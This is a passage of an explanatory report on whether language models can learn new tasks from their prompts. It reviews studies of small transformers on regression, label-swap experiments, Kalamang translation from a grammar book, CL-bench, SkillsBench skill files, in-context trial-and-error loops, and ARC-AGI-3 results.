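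In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on linear functions, on quadratic functions and on the functions computed by small neural networks. They then tested each network on the other two kinds, so that the examples fit nothing it had learned. With enough examples, the network's error came close to that of a model of the kind it was trained on, fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. For instance, a network trained on linear functions gave roughly the best linear fit to a quadratic function.

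This interpretation is especially convincing because the linear network's error on new inputs spiked at 20 examples, as a linear model's does when it has 20 unknown weights. With exactly 20 examples, such a model can pass through every example even if the true relationship isn't linear, but its weights can become extreme. Its error then rises sharply, before falling again with more examples.

Wang and colleagues also trained one network on all three kinds and tested it on four new ones, including cubic and square-root functions. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three specialised networks. They proved that, in a simpler setting, the prediction shifts towards the training tasks with the lowest error on the prompt's examples, and towards those with similar inputs.

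Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for how networks sort items under meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which looks like task learning. A network can do this by finding an example similar to the new item and copying its label. In their experiments, networks trained with more labels were better at using labels they had never seen. But when the rule for sorting the items changed from linear to quadratic, training with more labels no longer helped. They conclude that the ability isn't genuine learning of new tasks. They may be right about the mechanism, but a user could still apply new labels to any distinction the network can already make, and the supplier couldn't have listed all those labels in advance.

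These results are consistent with those of Raventós and Goddard. Small transformers can learn a new rule of a familiar kind, sometimes well outside the region where they were trained, but they show little sign of learning a new kind of rule. Other learners share this limitation, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples and every learner has to favour some over others. Ordinary linear regression, for example, can't fit a quadratic function unless someone adds the squared terms.

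### What follows for a specification?

Some systems that learn in context can still be specified. The linear network of Wang and colleagues, for example, could be described this way: "It accurately predicts further outputs of a linear function of 20 inputs, given enough examples. If the examples come from another kind of function, it predicts roughly what the best linear fit would." Like the one-sentence manual for a calculator, this description covers infinitely many tasks, and it also says how the network fails. Such a description is possible because the researchers knew which kinds of function the network had trained on and tested it on others.

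A list of the training tasks would be a worse specification, because it would leave out tasks the model can do. Above Raventós's threshold for the number of training tasks, the network could do any linear task of the right size, including those not on the list. A reviewer therefore needs to know which general procedures the model learned in training, and can't tell that from the data alone. With the same kind of data, a network trained on 64 tasks memorised them, while one trained on 32,768 learned a general procedure.

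A model with a fixed stock of procedures could still have an open-ended set of capabilities if it could combine those procedures freely. A thousand procedures, applied three in a row, give a billion sequences. The small experiments offer little evidence that models can combine procedures this freely. Yadlowsky's network couldn't add a line to a wave, although it had learned both. The networks that sorted items and then copied a label had been trained on exactly that combination. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by combining familiar content with a general operation such as copying or reordering, but they didn't test this.

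These findings may not carry over to language models. Most of the small networks trained directly on sequences of examples with answers, whereas a language model trains mainly on ordinary text, where such sequences are uncommon. The regression networks also received numbers directly rather than as tokens. When Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version that represented numbers as tokens, they couldn't get its error to fall much.

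The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to count tasks in text. In regression, a task is a list of weights, and the distance between two tasks is an angle. In text, researchers have no agreed way to decide whether summarising a contract and summarising a novel are one task or two, or how far either is from translating a poem. They therefore can't use Raventós's threshold of some 16,000 to 33,000 tasks to judge whether a language model's training was varied enough. Raventós and colleagues cautiously suggest that a moderate variety of training tasks may let language models solve many tasks quite unlike their training text.

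The regression networks had to infer each rule from examples and produce each answer in a single pass. A user can tell a language model the rule, such as "square each number, then add 3", and the model can work through it in a chain of thought. The networks' failure to blend a line with a wave is therefore weak evidence that a language model couldn't combine two skills when told how.

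## Can large models learn from the prompt what pretraining did not teach them?

Small transformers can learn a new rule from a prompt if the rule is of a familiar kind. To test whether a large language model can do the same, researchers have to give it something that pretraining didn't cover. They can rarely be sure that they have, because developers mostly keep their training data secret. Even if a search of the data found no exact copy, the model may have seen the same thing in other words or in another language.

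Researchers can get around this by inventing the material, such as the laws of a country that doesn't exist. They can also alter something real, for example by changing a scientific definition, so that a model relying on its memory will answer incorrectly. A third option is to find real material that hardly anyone has written about. In each case, they can ask the same questions without the material, and if the model still answers correctly, it didn't need the prompt.

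Such material is new only in some respects. An invented legal system still has courts, precedents and penalties, and any large model has been trained on text about thousands of those. Most of the disagreement about these experiments is over how much this overlap with the training data matters.

### What do examples teach?

The GPT-3 team couldn't tell whether their model learned from the examples in a prompt or used them only to recognise the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks, replacing the correct answers in the prompts' examples with random ones. Performance barely fell. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to lay out an answer. This supported task recognition, since wrong answers should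 badly mislead a model that learns its rule from the examples.

But random labels contain no rule, so a model that was able to learn might still fall back on what it knew. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead swapped the labels consistently. When the task was to judge film reviews, for example, they labelled every positive review negative and vice versa. They gave the model 16 examples for each label and marked its answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the swap would score as usual, while one that followed it perfectly would score close to zero.

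The model text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels in the prompt and 22.5% with swapped labels, so it was mostly following the examples even though they contradicted what it had learned about the words in training. PaLM scored as low as 31% with swapped labels. The original GPT-3 models never fell much below chance (50%), even at the largest size. The two studies are compatible because the largest model Min's team tested was GPT-3, which was too weak to show the effect.

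Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that the labels' meaning offered no clue to the task. Accuracy fell sharply in small models but only slightly in large ones. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored no better than chance with 8 billion or 62 billion parameters, but well above chance with 540 billion. Testing only the two smaller versions would not have revealed this ability.

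Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google tuned to follow instructions, was better than PaLM at learning labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following swapped labels. Even with every label swapped, its accuracy against the original labels never fell below chance, as it would have if the model had followed the swap. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to learn labels from examples but strengthens its reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more. This can't be true of all instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and followed the swap.

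These results refute the idea that examples only identify a task, but the model has very little to learn from them. It already knows which reviews are enthusiastic, so the examples only have to show which of two labels goes with which kind of review, which is one bit of information. In a further experiment, the largest models could also classify lists of numbers by a hidden linear rule, and there the rule itself had to come from the prompt.

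### Hundreds of examples

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind used longer context windows to give Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples. Performance improved on a wide range of tasks. With enough examples, the model learned swapped labels that it had gotten wrong with only a few, and it sometimes did about as well as a fine-tuned model.

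Not all of this improvement came from learning new rules. On some reasoning problems, a long list of questions without answers also helped a great deal. Such a list can help a model use what it learned about a subject in pretraining, but it gives the model no answers to learn from. Scores that rise as examples are added are therefore weak evidence that the model is learning the task from the prompt, unless the tester also tries the same questions without their answers.

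More examples don't always fix a model's errors, either. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, asked models to invent realistic rows for a table after seeing up to 100 real ones. They used three public tables, of credit card transactions, census records and bank customers, and two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each column, they compared how often each value appeared in the real table (P) and in 10,000 generated rows (Q), using the total variation distance:

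TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

This distance is the smallest share of the generated rows that would have to change for the frequencies to match. For columns of numbers, ten examples cut Qwen's average distance from around 0.5 to 0.2. The distance stayed much larger for columns with a dozen or more categories. In the bank table, which has a column for the month, the distance after 100 examples was still 0.38 for Qwen and 0.58 for Mistral. Copying the frequencies found in 100 random rows would have given about 0.12 to 0.14 on columns with this many categories, so the models made poor use of the examples in the prompt.

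With examples in the prompt, neither model ever generated a fraudulent transaction, even though the prompt stated that 0.58% of transactions in the real table were fraudulent. At that rate, about 58 of every 10,000 generated rows should have been fraudulent. Fine-tuning Qwen on a tenth of the table produced about nine. It also cut the average distance for categories to between a quarter and a sixth of the distance with 100 examples in the prompt.

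Pelusi and colleagues suggest that the models' estimates of how common each category is stay close to what they learned in pretraining. The comparison with fine-tuning is unequal, since a tenth of the credit card table is nearly 130,000 rows. The task is also unusual because each row came from a separate call with the same prompt, so the model couldn't keep a tally and had to give every value the right probability each time. A model with access to a programming tool could count the examples and draw from them at random. The finding is a good reason to doubt that small models can pick up frequencies from examples, but it provides little evidence about whether larger ones can learn a rule.

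### A language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), by Garrett Tanzer, the linguist Eline Visser and colleagues, tested whether models that knew almost no Kalamang could translate between it and English with the help of reference materials in the prompt. These materials were Visser's grammar of about 500 pages, a word list, and about 400 sentences with English translations. For comparison, a person learned the language from the same sources and took the same test.

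The benchmark scores translations with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who studied the materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

Most models at the time couldn't process the whole book at once. In 2024, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 described giving the model the full grammar, the word list and the sentences in one prompt. The model's translations into Kalamang were about as good as the human learner's. This became a famous example of in-context learning because the model seemed to have learned a language by reading a textbook.

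In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested which parts of a grammar book help a model translate. A grammar book contains explanations, such as how the language marks possession, and example sentences with translations. Aycock's team tested each separately in the prompt and found that almost all the improvement came from the translated sentences. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the models had seen some of in training. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on the sentences did about as well as a language model with the book in its prompt.

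Grammatical information did help models with two other tasks, judging whether sentences were grammatical and labeling the parts of words with their functions. A short summary of the language's grammatical features gave the best results on both.

The models learned to translate Kalamang from the prompt. They could hardly translate it without the prompt, and the sentences in it were as new to them as the explanations. But they seem to have translated by finding words and phrases in similar sentences and reusing them, rather than by applying rules. On this evidence, 50 pages of worked examples may change what a model can do more than 500 pages of theory, so a supplier who wants to predict the effect of pasting a manual into the prompt needs to know what the manual contains.

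It is unclear how far this holds for current models. To apply a rule of grammar, a translator has to find it, work out whether it covers the sentence, and combine it with other rules. Models that reason at length before they answer may be better at this than the models of 2024 were.

### Invented laws and manuals

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team from Tencent and Fudan University, built a much broader test called CL-bench. Experts wrote 500 contexts using all three methods of getting new material: invention, alteration and the use of obscure or very recent sources. A context is a document or collection of documents, averaging about 10,000 tokens, with up to 12 tasks attached. Each context and its tasks took around 20 hours to prepare. There are four types:

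| What the context supplies | An example | Tasks solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The legal system of an invented country | 25.3% |
| A system of rules | A new programming language | 23.7% |
| A procedure | The manual for a new product | 23.8% |
| Data or a simulation | Measurements from which to work out a law | 18.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best overall when the test came out in February 2026, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Ten leading models averaged 17.2%. Without the contexts, the success rate was below 1%, so nearly all the tasks GPT-5.1 solved depended on what was in the prompt.

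The scores look very low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a model gets no credit unless it meets all of them. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. Real errors cluster, so this isn't an estimate of how many criteria the models met, but a model that scored 24% could still have learned something from the documents in the tasks it failed. About a third of GPT-5.1's failures included a formatting error, although most also involved ignoring or misusing something in the context.

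One task illustrates these errors. The context was a manual for software that controls delivery drones. A user wanted to send hazardous cargo in gusting wind and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that wasn't in the manual. Google's Gemini 3 Pro identified the command as nonexistent and refused to use it. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the manual's compulsory request for airspace clearance and didn't specify the drone or its destination. Its response met two of the task's four criteria.

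Models did better with some kinds of material than others. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that involved finding and applying written regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those based on invented mathematics. Every model did worse at working out a law from data than at applying one stated in the context. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

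Scores have hardly moved since February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.1%. In July, Tencent reported 24.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for its own new model, Hy3, according to *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. Hy3 scored 17.0% on a companion test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), which replaces manuals and rulebooks with group conversations, personal archives and records of behaviour. Stronger models have come out since July, so these figures may understate what the best models can do now.

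There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Tencent both sets the tests and competes on them, and *Hy3 preview*, its page for an earlier version of the model, describes the two tests as coming from the company's own business scenarios. A language model, GPT-5.1, marks the solutions. Human checkers agreed with it on more than 90 of 100, which is good but leaves room for errors larger than the gap between Hy3 and Claude. The tasks are also public now, and their invented laws will not be new to a model that has trained on them.

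CL-bench also tests a mixture of learning and looking things up. One of its criteria requires the production budget of a *Star Wars* film as stated in a particular source in the context. A model that finds the figure has used the prompt but hasn't learned a new skill. The score below 1% without the contexts doesn't distinguish learning from lookup, because both kinds of task can be impossible without the document. Judging a case under an invented legal code is much closer to what people mean by learning, and models sometimes succeed at it.

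### Skill files

Companies now package this kind of material for AI agents as skills, which are folders of written instructions that sometimes include scripts, templates or reference documents. The agent's scaffold makes the skills available to the model, which can read one when a task seems to call for it. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections in the spring of 2026, up from 37,000 in January. That total includes some duplicates, but no supplier could have tested its model with more than a small fraction of them.

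*SkillsBench* measures how much skills help agents by giving them the same tasks with and without skills. The current version has 87 tasks from areas such as finance, chemistry and software, most of which would take a specialist one to four hours. An automatic test decides whether each attempt succeeds. Li and colleagues tried 18 combinations of model and scaffold, three times on every task. Expert-selected skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

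To keep answers out of the skills, the team required each skill to cover a class of problems and used automatic checks to reject any that contained a task's expected output or file names. Some gains were still very large. On a task about detecting intruders in a computer network, the skill raised agents' success rate from 0% to 81.5%.

Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7), which fits the idea that they fill gaps left by pretraining. The most useful ones contained details an agent couldn't have guessed, such as the quirks of a data source or the file format the test required. Many included ready-made scripts. Part of the improvement therefore came from running these scripts or knowing what the marking software required, neither of which involves much learning by the model.

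Li and colleagues also tested three combinations with skills the models wrote themselves, and all three scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skill. The same three gained 18 to 25 points from the experts' skills. This suggests that the experts' skills did more than remind models of what they already knew, since reminders the models wrote themselves should also have helped. However, the agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, or spent effort on writing them that the task required. The study also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length.

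Buyers should not expect the 16.6-point average gain on ordinary work, because the team rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *Skill-Venus* (2026) considers the gaps in *SkillsBench* too small to compare agents well, and built its own test from tasks chosen for how much skills help. *SkillsBench* has also changed as its makers replaced and edited tasks, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

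Extra instructions can also lower performance. Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the skill prescribed a method too elaborate for the job. Short and medium-length skills raised success rates by around 20 percentage points, but the most comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7. Results also depended on the scaffold. With the same skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 60.8% of the time in one scaffold and 52.8% in another. Anyone stating what a model can do with a given document therefore has to test it with that document, in the software customers will use.

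### Is it only recombination?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that the models learned nothing new, because the prompt can supply facts, names and rules, but the operations that use them must already be in the weights. Dou and colleagues make a similar point about CL-bench, saying that the knowledge is new but the model already has the ability to reason with it.

The failures fit this view. Models translated Kalamang by matching sentences, which they had practised on hundreds of languages, and gained little from grammar rules. They did worst on CL-bench when they had to find a rule themselves. When small transformers were given an unfamiliar kind of function, they fitted the nearest familiar kind. If a model's operations are limited in this way, a supplier might be able to specify how reliably the model can look up a fact, apply a written rule or imitate an example.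 The user would then supply the facts and rules.

The sceptic's opponents can accept this whole account of the mechanism. A lawyer who studies a foreign legal code also relies on reading and reasoning skills acquired long before, and we still say the lawyer has learned the code. An operation such as "apply the written rule to this case" covers every rule that anyone can write down, including rules for harmful tasks. On their view, "only recombination" describes how a model works and does not limit what it can do.

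The second argument seems right about what could be possible, but it assumes that models can combine their operations reliably. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. So a model with a limited set of operations can be unable to do long tasks, and a modest improvement in those operations can make many such tasks feasible at once without adding any new kind of ability. A specification that listed the operations would leave out most of that change.

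Experiments could separate the two positions better than they have so far. One experiment would measure a model's success at several operations separately, then test it on combinations it is very unlikely to have encountered. If the separate success rates roughly predict its success on the combinations, even as the chains get longer, then recombination is open-ended, though also fairly predictable. If the model can do every part but fails when it has to combine them, the sceptics are right about something important. Li and colleagues propose a version of this test for skills as future work. They found that tasks supplied with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 19.0 for tasks with two or three, but the tasks with more skills may have been harder.

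Another experiment would vary strangeness and length separately. Testers could write two new games with equally long rulebooks, one a variant of chess and the other unlike any existing game. They would write new games for each round of testing. Sceptics should expect models to do much worse at the strange game. If the length of the rulebook matters more than its strangeness, the limit is how much material a model can handle at once, and longer context windows and better training may raise it.

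The cleanest test would use a language model whose training data researchers can search. For example, they could train a model only on text from before 1930 and put a textbook on a modern programming language in its prompt. They would also need to give a second model of the same size, trained on recent text, a textbook on a programming language invented for the test. If both models learned to write working programs, it would be hard to argue that a model can learn a kind of task from its prompt only if its training data included that kind of task. If only the second model did, its advantage would probably have come from the other programming languages in its training data.

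## How far can a model improve by trial and error within one episode?

People wrote most of the manuals, examples and skill files in the experiments so far. A model can also produce its own learning material, by attempting a task, seeing how well it did and trying again with the record in its prompt. An episode is one continuous run of this kind, during which the context grows and the weights stay fixed. (Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call each attempt an episode, so one episode in the sense used here can contain dozens of theirs.)

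### A loop with fixed weights

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a system's weights. In in-context reinforcement learning, software instead adds each attempt and its reward to the prompt for the next one. For a task x, attempt number n works like this:

a<sub>n</sub> ~ π<sub>θ</sub>( · | x, C<sub>n</sub>)

C<sub>n+1</sub> = C<sub>n</sub> followed by (a<sub>n</sub>, r<sub>n</sub>)

Here a<sub>n</sub> is the attempt, r<sub>n</sub> is its reward, and C<sub>n</sub> is the record of all earlier attempts, which is empty at the start. The policy, π<sub>θ</sub>, gives the probability of every possible attempt, and ~ means that the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The weights, θ, have no subscript n because they never change. The model can still behave differently on its tenth attempt because the record is longer by then.

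Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11, using each once. A scorer rates every step from 0 to 3, according to how likely the remaining numbers are to reach 24. After one failed attempt, the prompt might contain this record:

```
11 - 5 = 6     left: 2, 6, 8    Reward: 3
6 × 2 = 12     left: 8, 12      Reward: 0
12 + 8 = 20    left: 20         Reward: 0
```

A model that learns from the rewards would keep the first step and change the second. Dividing 8 by 2 leaves 4 and 6, and 6 × 4 = 24. A model that only copies what it sees might multiply 6 by 2 again.

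Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the term "in-context reinforcement learning" in 2022 with a method called Algorithm Distillation. They recorded the training runs of reinforcement learning algorithms, from poor play to competent play, and trained a transformer to predict the next action from the record so far. On new tasks, the transformer improved as the record of its own attempts grew, even when the best choices were the opposite of those in its training tasks.

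Language models trained on ordinary text did badly at trial and error in early tests. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave models bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of paying out. A good player tries every option enough times to find the best one. The models often settled on an option after some early luck and never went back to a better one. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and an outside program summarised its results so far.

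Attention is capable of doing better in principle. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, proved that a single layer of simplified attention can exactly imitate an algorithm that plays bandit problems. In the simplest version of the algorithm, each option has this score after t rounds:

score = (c / t) × (total reward from the option − λ × number of times tried)

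The constant c sets how strongly the player reacts to rewards, and an option's score is positive if its average reward is above the threshold λ. The player favours options with higher scores and sometimes picks one at random, so it never stops exploring. Attention can easily compute both totals because they are sums over earlier attempts. But the proof is about a network trained on records of this algorithm, so it doesn't show that pretraining on text produces anything similar.

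### Fifty attempts at a puzzle

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reward Is Enough* that general-purpose models can already improve by trial and error within one episode. Their prompt contained a description of the task, the model's earlier attempts with their rewards, and a short instruction. In one version, the instruction alternated between requesting something different from every earlier attempt and requesting the best answer the model could give based on its most successful ones. In another, the model chose between the two. The only feedback was a number after the word "Reward".

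The main test used 100 puzzles of the kind above, known as the Game of 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both played the game and scored the steps, so the rewards could be wrong. A separate program checked the answers to measure success.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One answer, worked out in a few steps | 6% |
| One answer after a long chain of thought | 47% |
| 50 independent attempts | 49% |
| Self-Refine: criticise each answer in words, then revise it | 47% |
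| Reflexion: write down lessons after each attempt | 44% |
| Rewards in the context, model chooses whether to explore | 84% |
| Rewards in the context, alternating instructions | 90% |

For the methods that make repeated attempts, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts was right, so 90% is not the success rate of the fiftieth attempt. This way of counting raises scores even without learning. If a model had a 6% chance of solving any puzzle on each attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve 95% of the puzzles. The independent attempts actually solved 49%, so about half the puzzles had little chance of being solved by repeated guessing. The loop with rewards solved most of those.

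The loop also beat other methods on other tasks. In creative writing, the model had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in a given sentence. An automatic judge preferred the loop's passages to those from independent attempts 94% of the time, and to those from Reflexion 59% of the time. ScienceWorld is a text game in which the player carries out school science experiments. Using rewards from the game, GPT-4.1 mini eventually scored about 20% higher with the loop than with rival methods.

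The results in competition mathematics were less clear. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 22.5% to 46.7% on AIME, an American contest, but it reached 43.3% with Self-Refine, a difference of one problem in a set of 30. With the model's built-in reasoning mode on, Self-Refine scored higher, 83.3% to 80.0%.

Song and colleagues also found that performance dropped when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts. Asking the model for a different answer each time, without rewards, did much worse than the full method, so variety alone doesn't explain the gains.

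In the most informative experiment, the model tried to write the abstract of a scientific paper published after its training data ended. Its reward was a score for how much of the real abstract's wording it included, and this score was its only information about the hidden text. Scores kept rising over 200 attempts, whereas those from independent attempts and Reflexion soon levelled off. But longer answers tend to include more of the right words, so length could explain part of the rise.

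### Does the reward matter?

If a model learns from rewards, false rewards should ruin its progress. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using Python programming problems and ScienceWorld. They ran the trial-and-error loop with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, and flipped rewards that marked the best attempts as the worst. Qwen-3.5-9B did better with true rewards than when it made independent attempts. But it did about as well with random rewards or none as with true ones, and flipped rewards made it only slightly worse on the programming problems.

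Kwon and colleagues then looked at what the model did with its earlier attempts. They put ten programs in the prompt and counted how often a new program had the same structure as one of them:

| In the prompt | Same as the worst program | Same as the best | Same as any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Ten programs, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Ten programs with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |

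When the model was shown the programs, its rate of copying roughly doubled, and copying of the worst program rose more than copying of the best. The rate stayed at about 30% when the model was told to try something different. Moving the best program to the end of the list raised the rate at which it was copied from 3.0% to 13.2%, a far larger effect than any reward had. Scrambling the middle of the earlier attempts, or inserting errors that stopped the programs from running, hardly changed performance. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the loop works mostly by imitation. They compare this to the finding by Min and colleagues that models did nearly as well when the examples in a prompt had random labels.

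True rewards made the model copy the worst program less and the best one more. Showing the model the best program raised the rate at which it produced that program by 0.7 percentage points, and adding rewards raised it by a further 1.2 points. Kwon and colleagues call the effect of rewards small largely because they compare it with how much more likely the model was to produce the worst program after seeing it.

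They also tested six models on programming problems with a fixed set of earlier attempts. True rewards beat no record, random rewards and flipped rewards in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In 133 others, the model improved, but false rewards did at least as well as true ones. This second group includes ties, which must have been common, because without them true rewards would have come first by luck alone in about a third of the improved cases, or roughly 50. The result therefore shows that models rarely needed rewards on these problems, but it doesn't show that they can't use them.

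All six models were small or mid-sized. The finding about random labels was misleading for larger models, which followed swapped labels that smaller ones ignored, and larger models may likewise use rewards that smaller ones ignore. Imitation also doesn't easily explain the hidden abstracts, because a model can't copy its best attempts more than its worst without some signal of which are best. The obvious experiment is to repeat the hidden-abstracts test on a large model with the rewards flipped. If the model learns from rewards, its abstracts should move away from the real ones.

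How far we should expect a model to improve depends partly on whether it is imitating its own attempts or learning from reward. Kwon and colleagues point out that imitation mostly makes a model better at things it already does some of the time. Learning from reward could lead it to answers that it would almost never have produced unprompted.

### Training a model to learn from its attempts

Developers can also train a model to make better use of its attempts. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, let a model attempt the same task three times and rewarded it for the total number of successes. A failed first attempt could then still pay off if it revealed something useful. The aim was to keep regret low:

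regret = T × J* − expected total score over T attempts

J* is the average score per attempt of an ideal player who already knows the task's hidden details, such as the map of a maze. If that player always succeeds, J* is 1. In that case, a model that succeeds 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on its first, second and third attempts has a regret, or total shortfall from J*, of 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. A model that stays at 20% has a regret of 2.4.

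Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then fixed the weights and tested the models on mazes and on Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from clues. The third attempt went as follows for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
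| The five games, rewarded for single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| The five games, rewarded over three attempts | 55% | 59% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same games made the model better at mazes but no better at using clues from earlier attempts at Mastermind. With the new training, a 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.2 across the two tests. Mastermind was somewhat familiar, since Wordle is much the same game played with words.

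Increasing model size helped most on the third attempt and little on the first, where the largest model sometimes did worse than a smaller one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the largest model was using its first attempt to gather information. A tester who allowed only one attempt could have concluded that the largest model was weaker, even though it was the best learner.

The maze or hidden sequence stayed the same for all three attempts, so the model was learning about one puzzle at a time. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, studied whether lessons carry over to tasks the model hasn't tried. In their In-context Training task, one model attempts a small batch of tasks, and a second model, the reflector, reads the records and rewrites the first model's system prompt. The first model then attempts a batch of new tasks. Shalev and colleagues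 trained only the reflector and tested it on types of task not included in its training.

In one such type of task, the first model had to cool an object and put it somewhere in a simulated house. It kept failing to find a cool potato, so the reflector added advice to look in places such as the fridge. With batches of three tasks, the success rate was 13% with the initial prompt. The best prompt from ten rounds raised it to 42% with an untrained reflector and 49% with a trained one.

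Shalev and colleagues picked the best of the ten prompts by its score on the same tasks they used for the final result, so luck inflates the gain over the initial prompt. The comparison between the two reflectors is fair because both had the same advantage. The researchers also report that prompts kept improving after the fourth round, where the reflector's training had stopped, but the evidence for this is weak. Rounds five to ten make up 60% of the rounds but produced only about half of the best prompts in the simulated house and about a third in a second set of games. If prompts had improved steadily, most of the best ones would have come from these later rounds. Most of the learning probably happened in the first few rounds.

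### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this to a series of levels. The score depends on how many actions the player takes to complete each level compared with people seeing the game for the first time (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The scoring squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for that level. Exploratory actions count too, so the score measures how quickly a model learns.

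Early in 2026, leading models learned almost nothing from these games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and taken fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

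These scores show that a model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. Developers can train on the public games, so newer models may start out better at exploring, but they still have to learn the rules of each new game by playing. The games also give a model much more to learn from than a reward does, because the model sees what changed on the screen after each action. Even if Kwon and colleagues are right that models make little use of a numerical reward alone, models may learn a great deal from seeing what their actions do.

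### When the context ends

Long games produce more text than a context window holds, so the software around the model has to discard some of it. When GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2026, OpenAI traced the problem to this software. According to the technology site Noqta, the test software deleted the model's reasoning after each action, so the model could see that it had moved a purple block but not the hypothesis behind the move. Once the record passed about 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part, which held the first discoveries about how the game worked.

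OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. The changes let the model keep its reasoning and compact its context, replacing a long record with a shorter version. Its output per game fell to about a sixth of what it had been. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official software.

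GPT-6 Astra's results show the same effect. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second version also preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot when the model had only its notes, but made almost no difference when it could keep its earlier thinking. In a similar comparison, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

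Memory files let a model continue learning in a new context. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a much smaller open model, with no training on the test games. Each agent tests its guesses with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it can read in its next context. The best version scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

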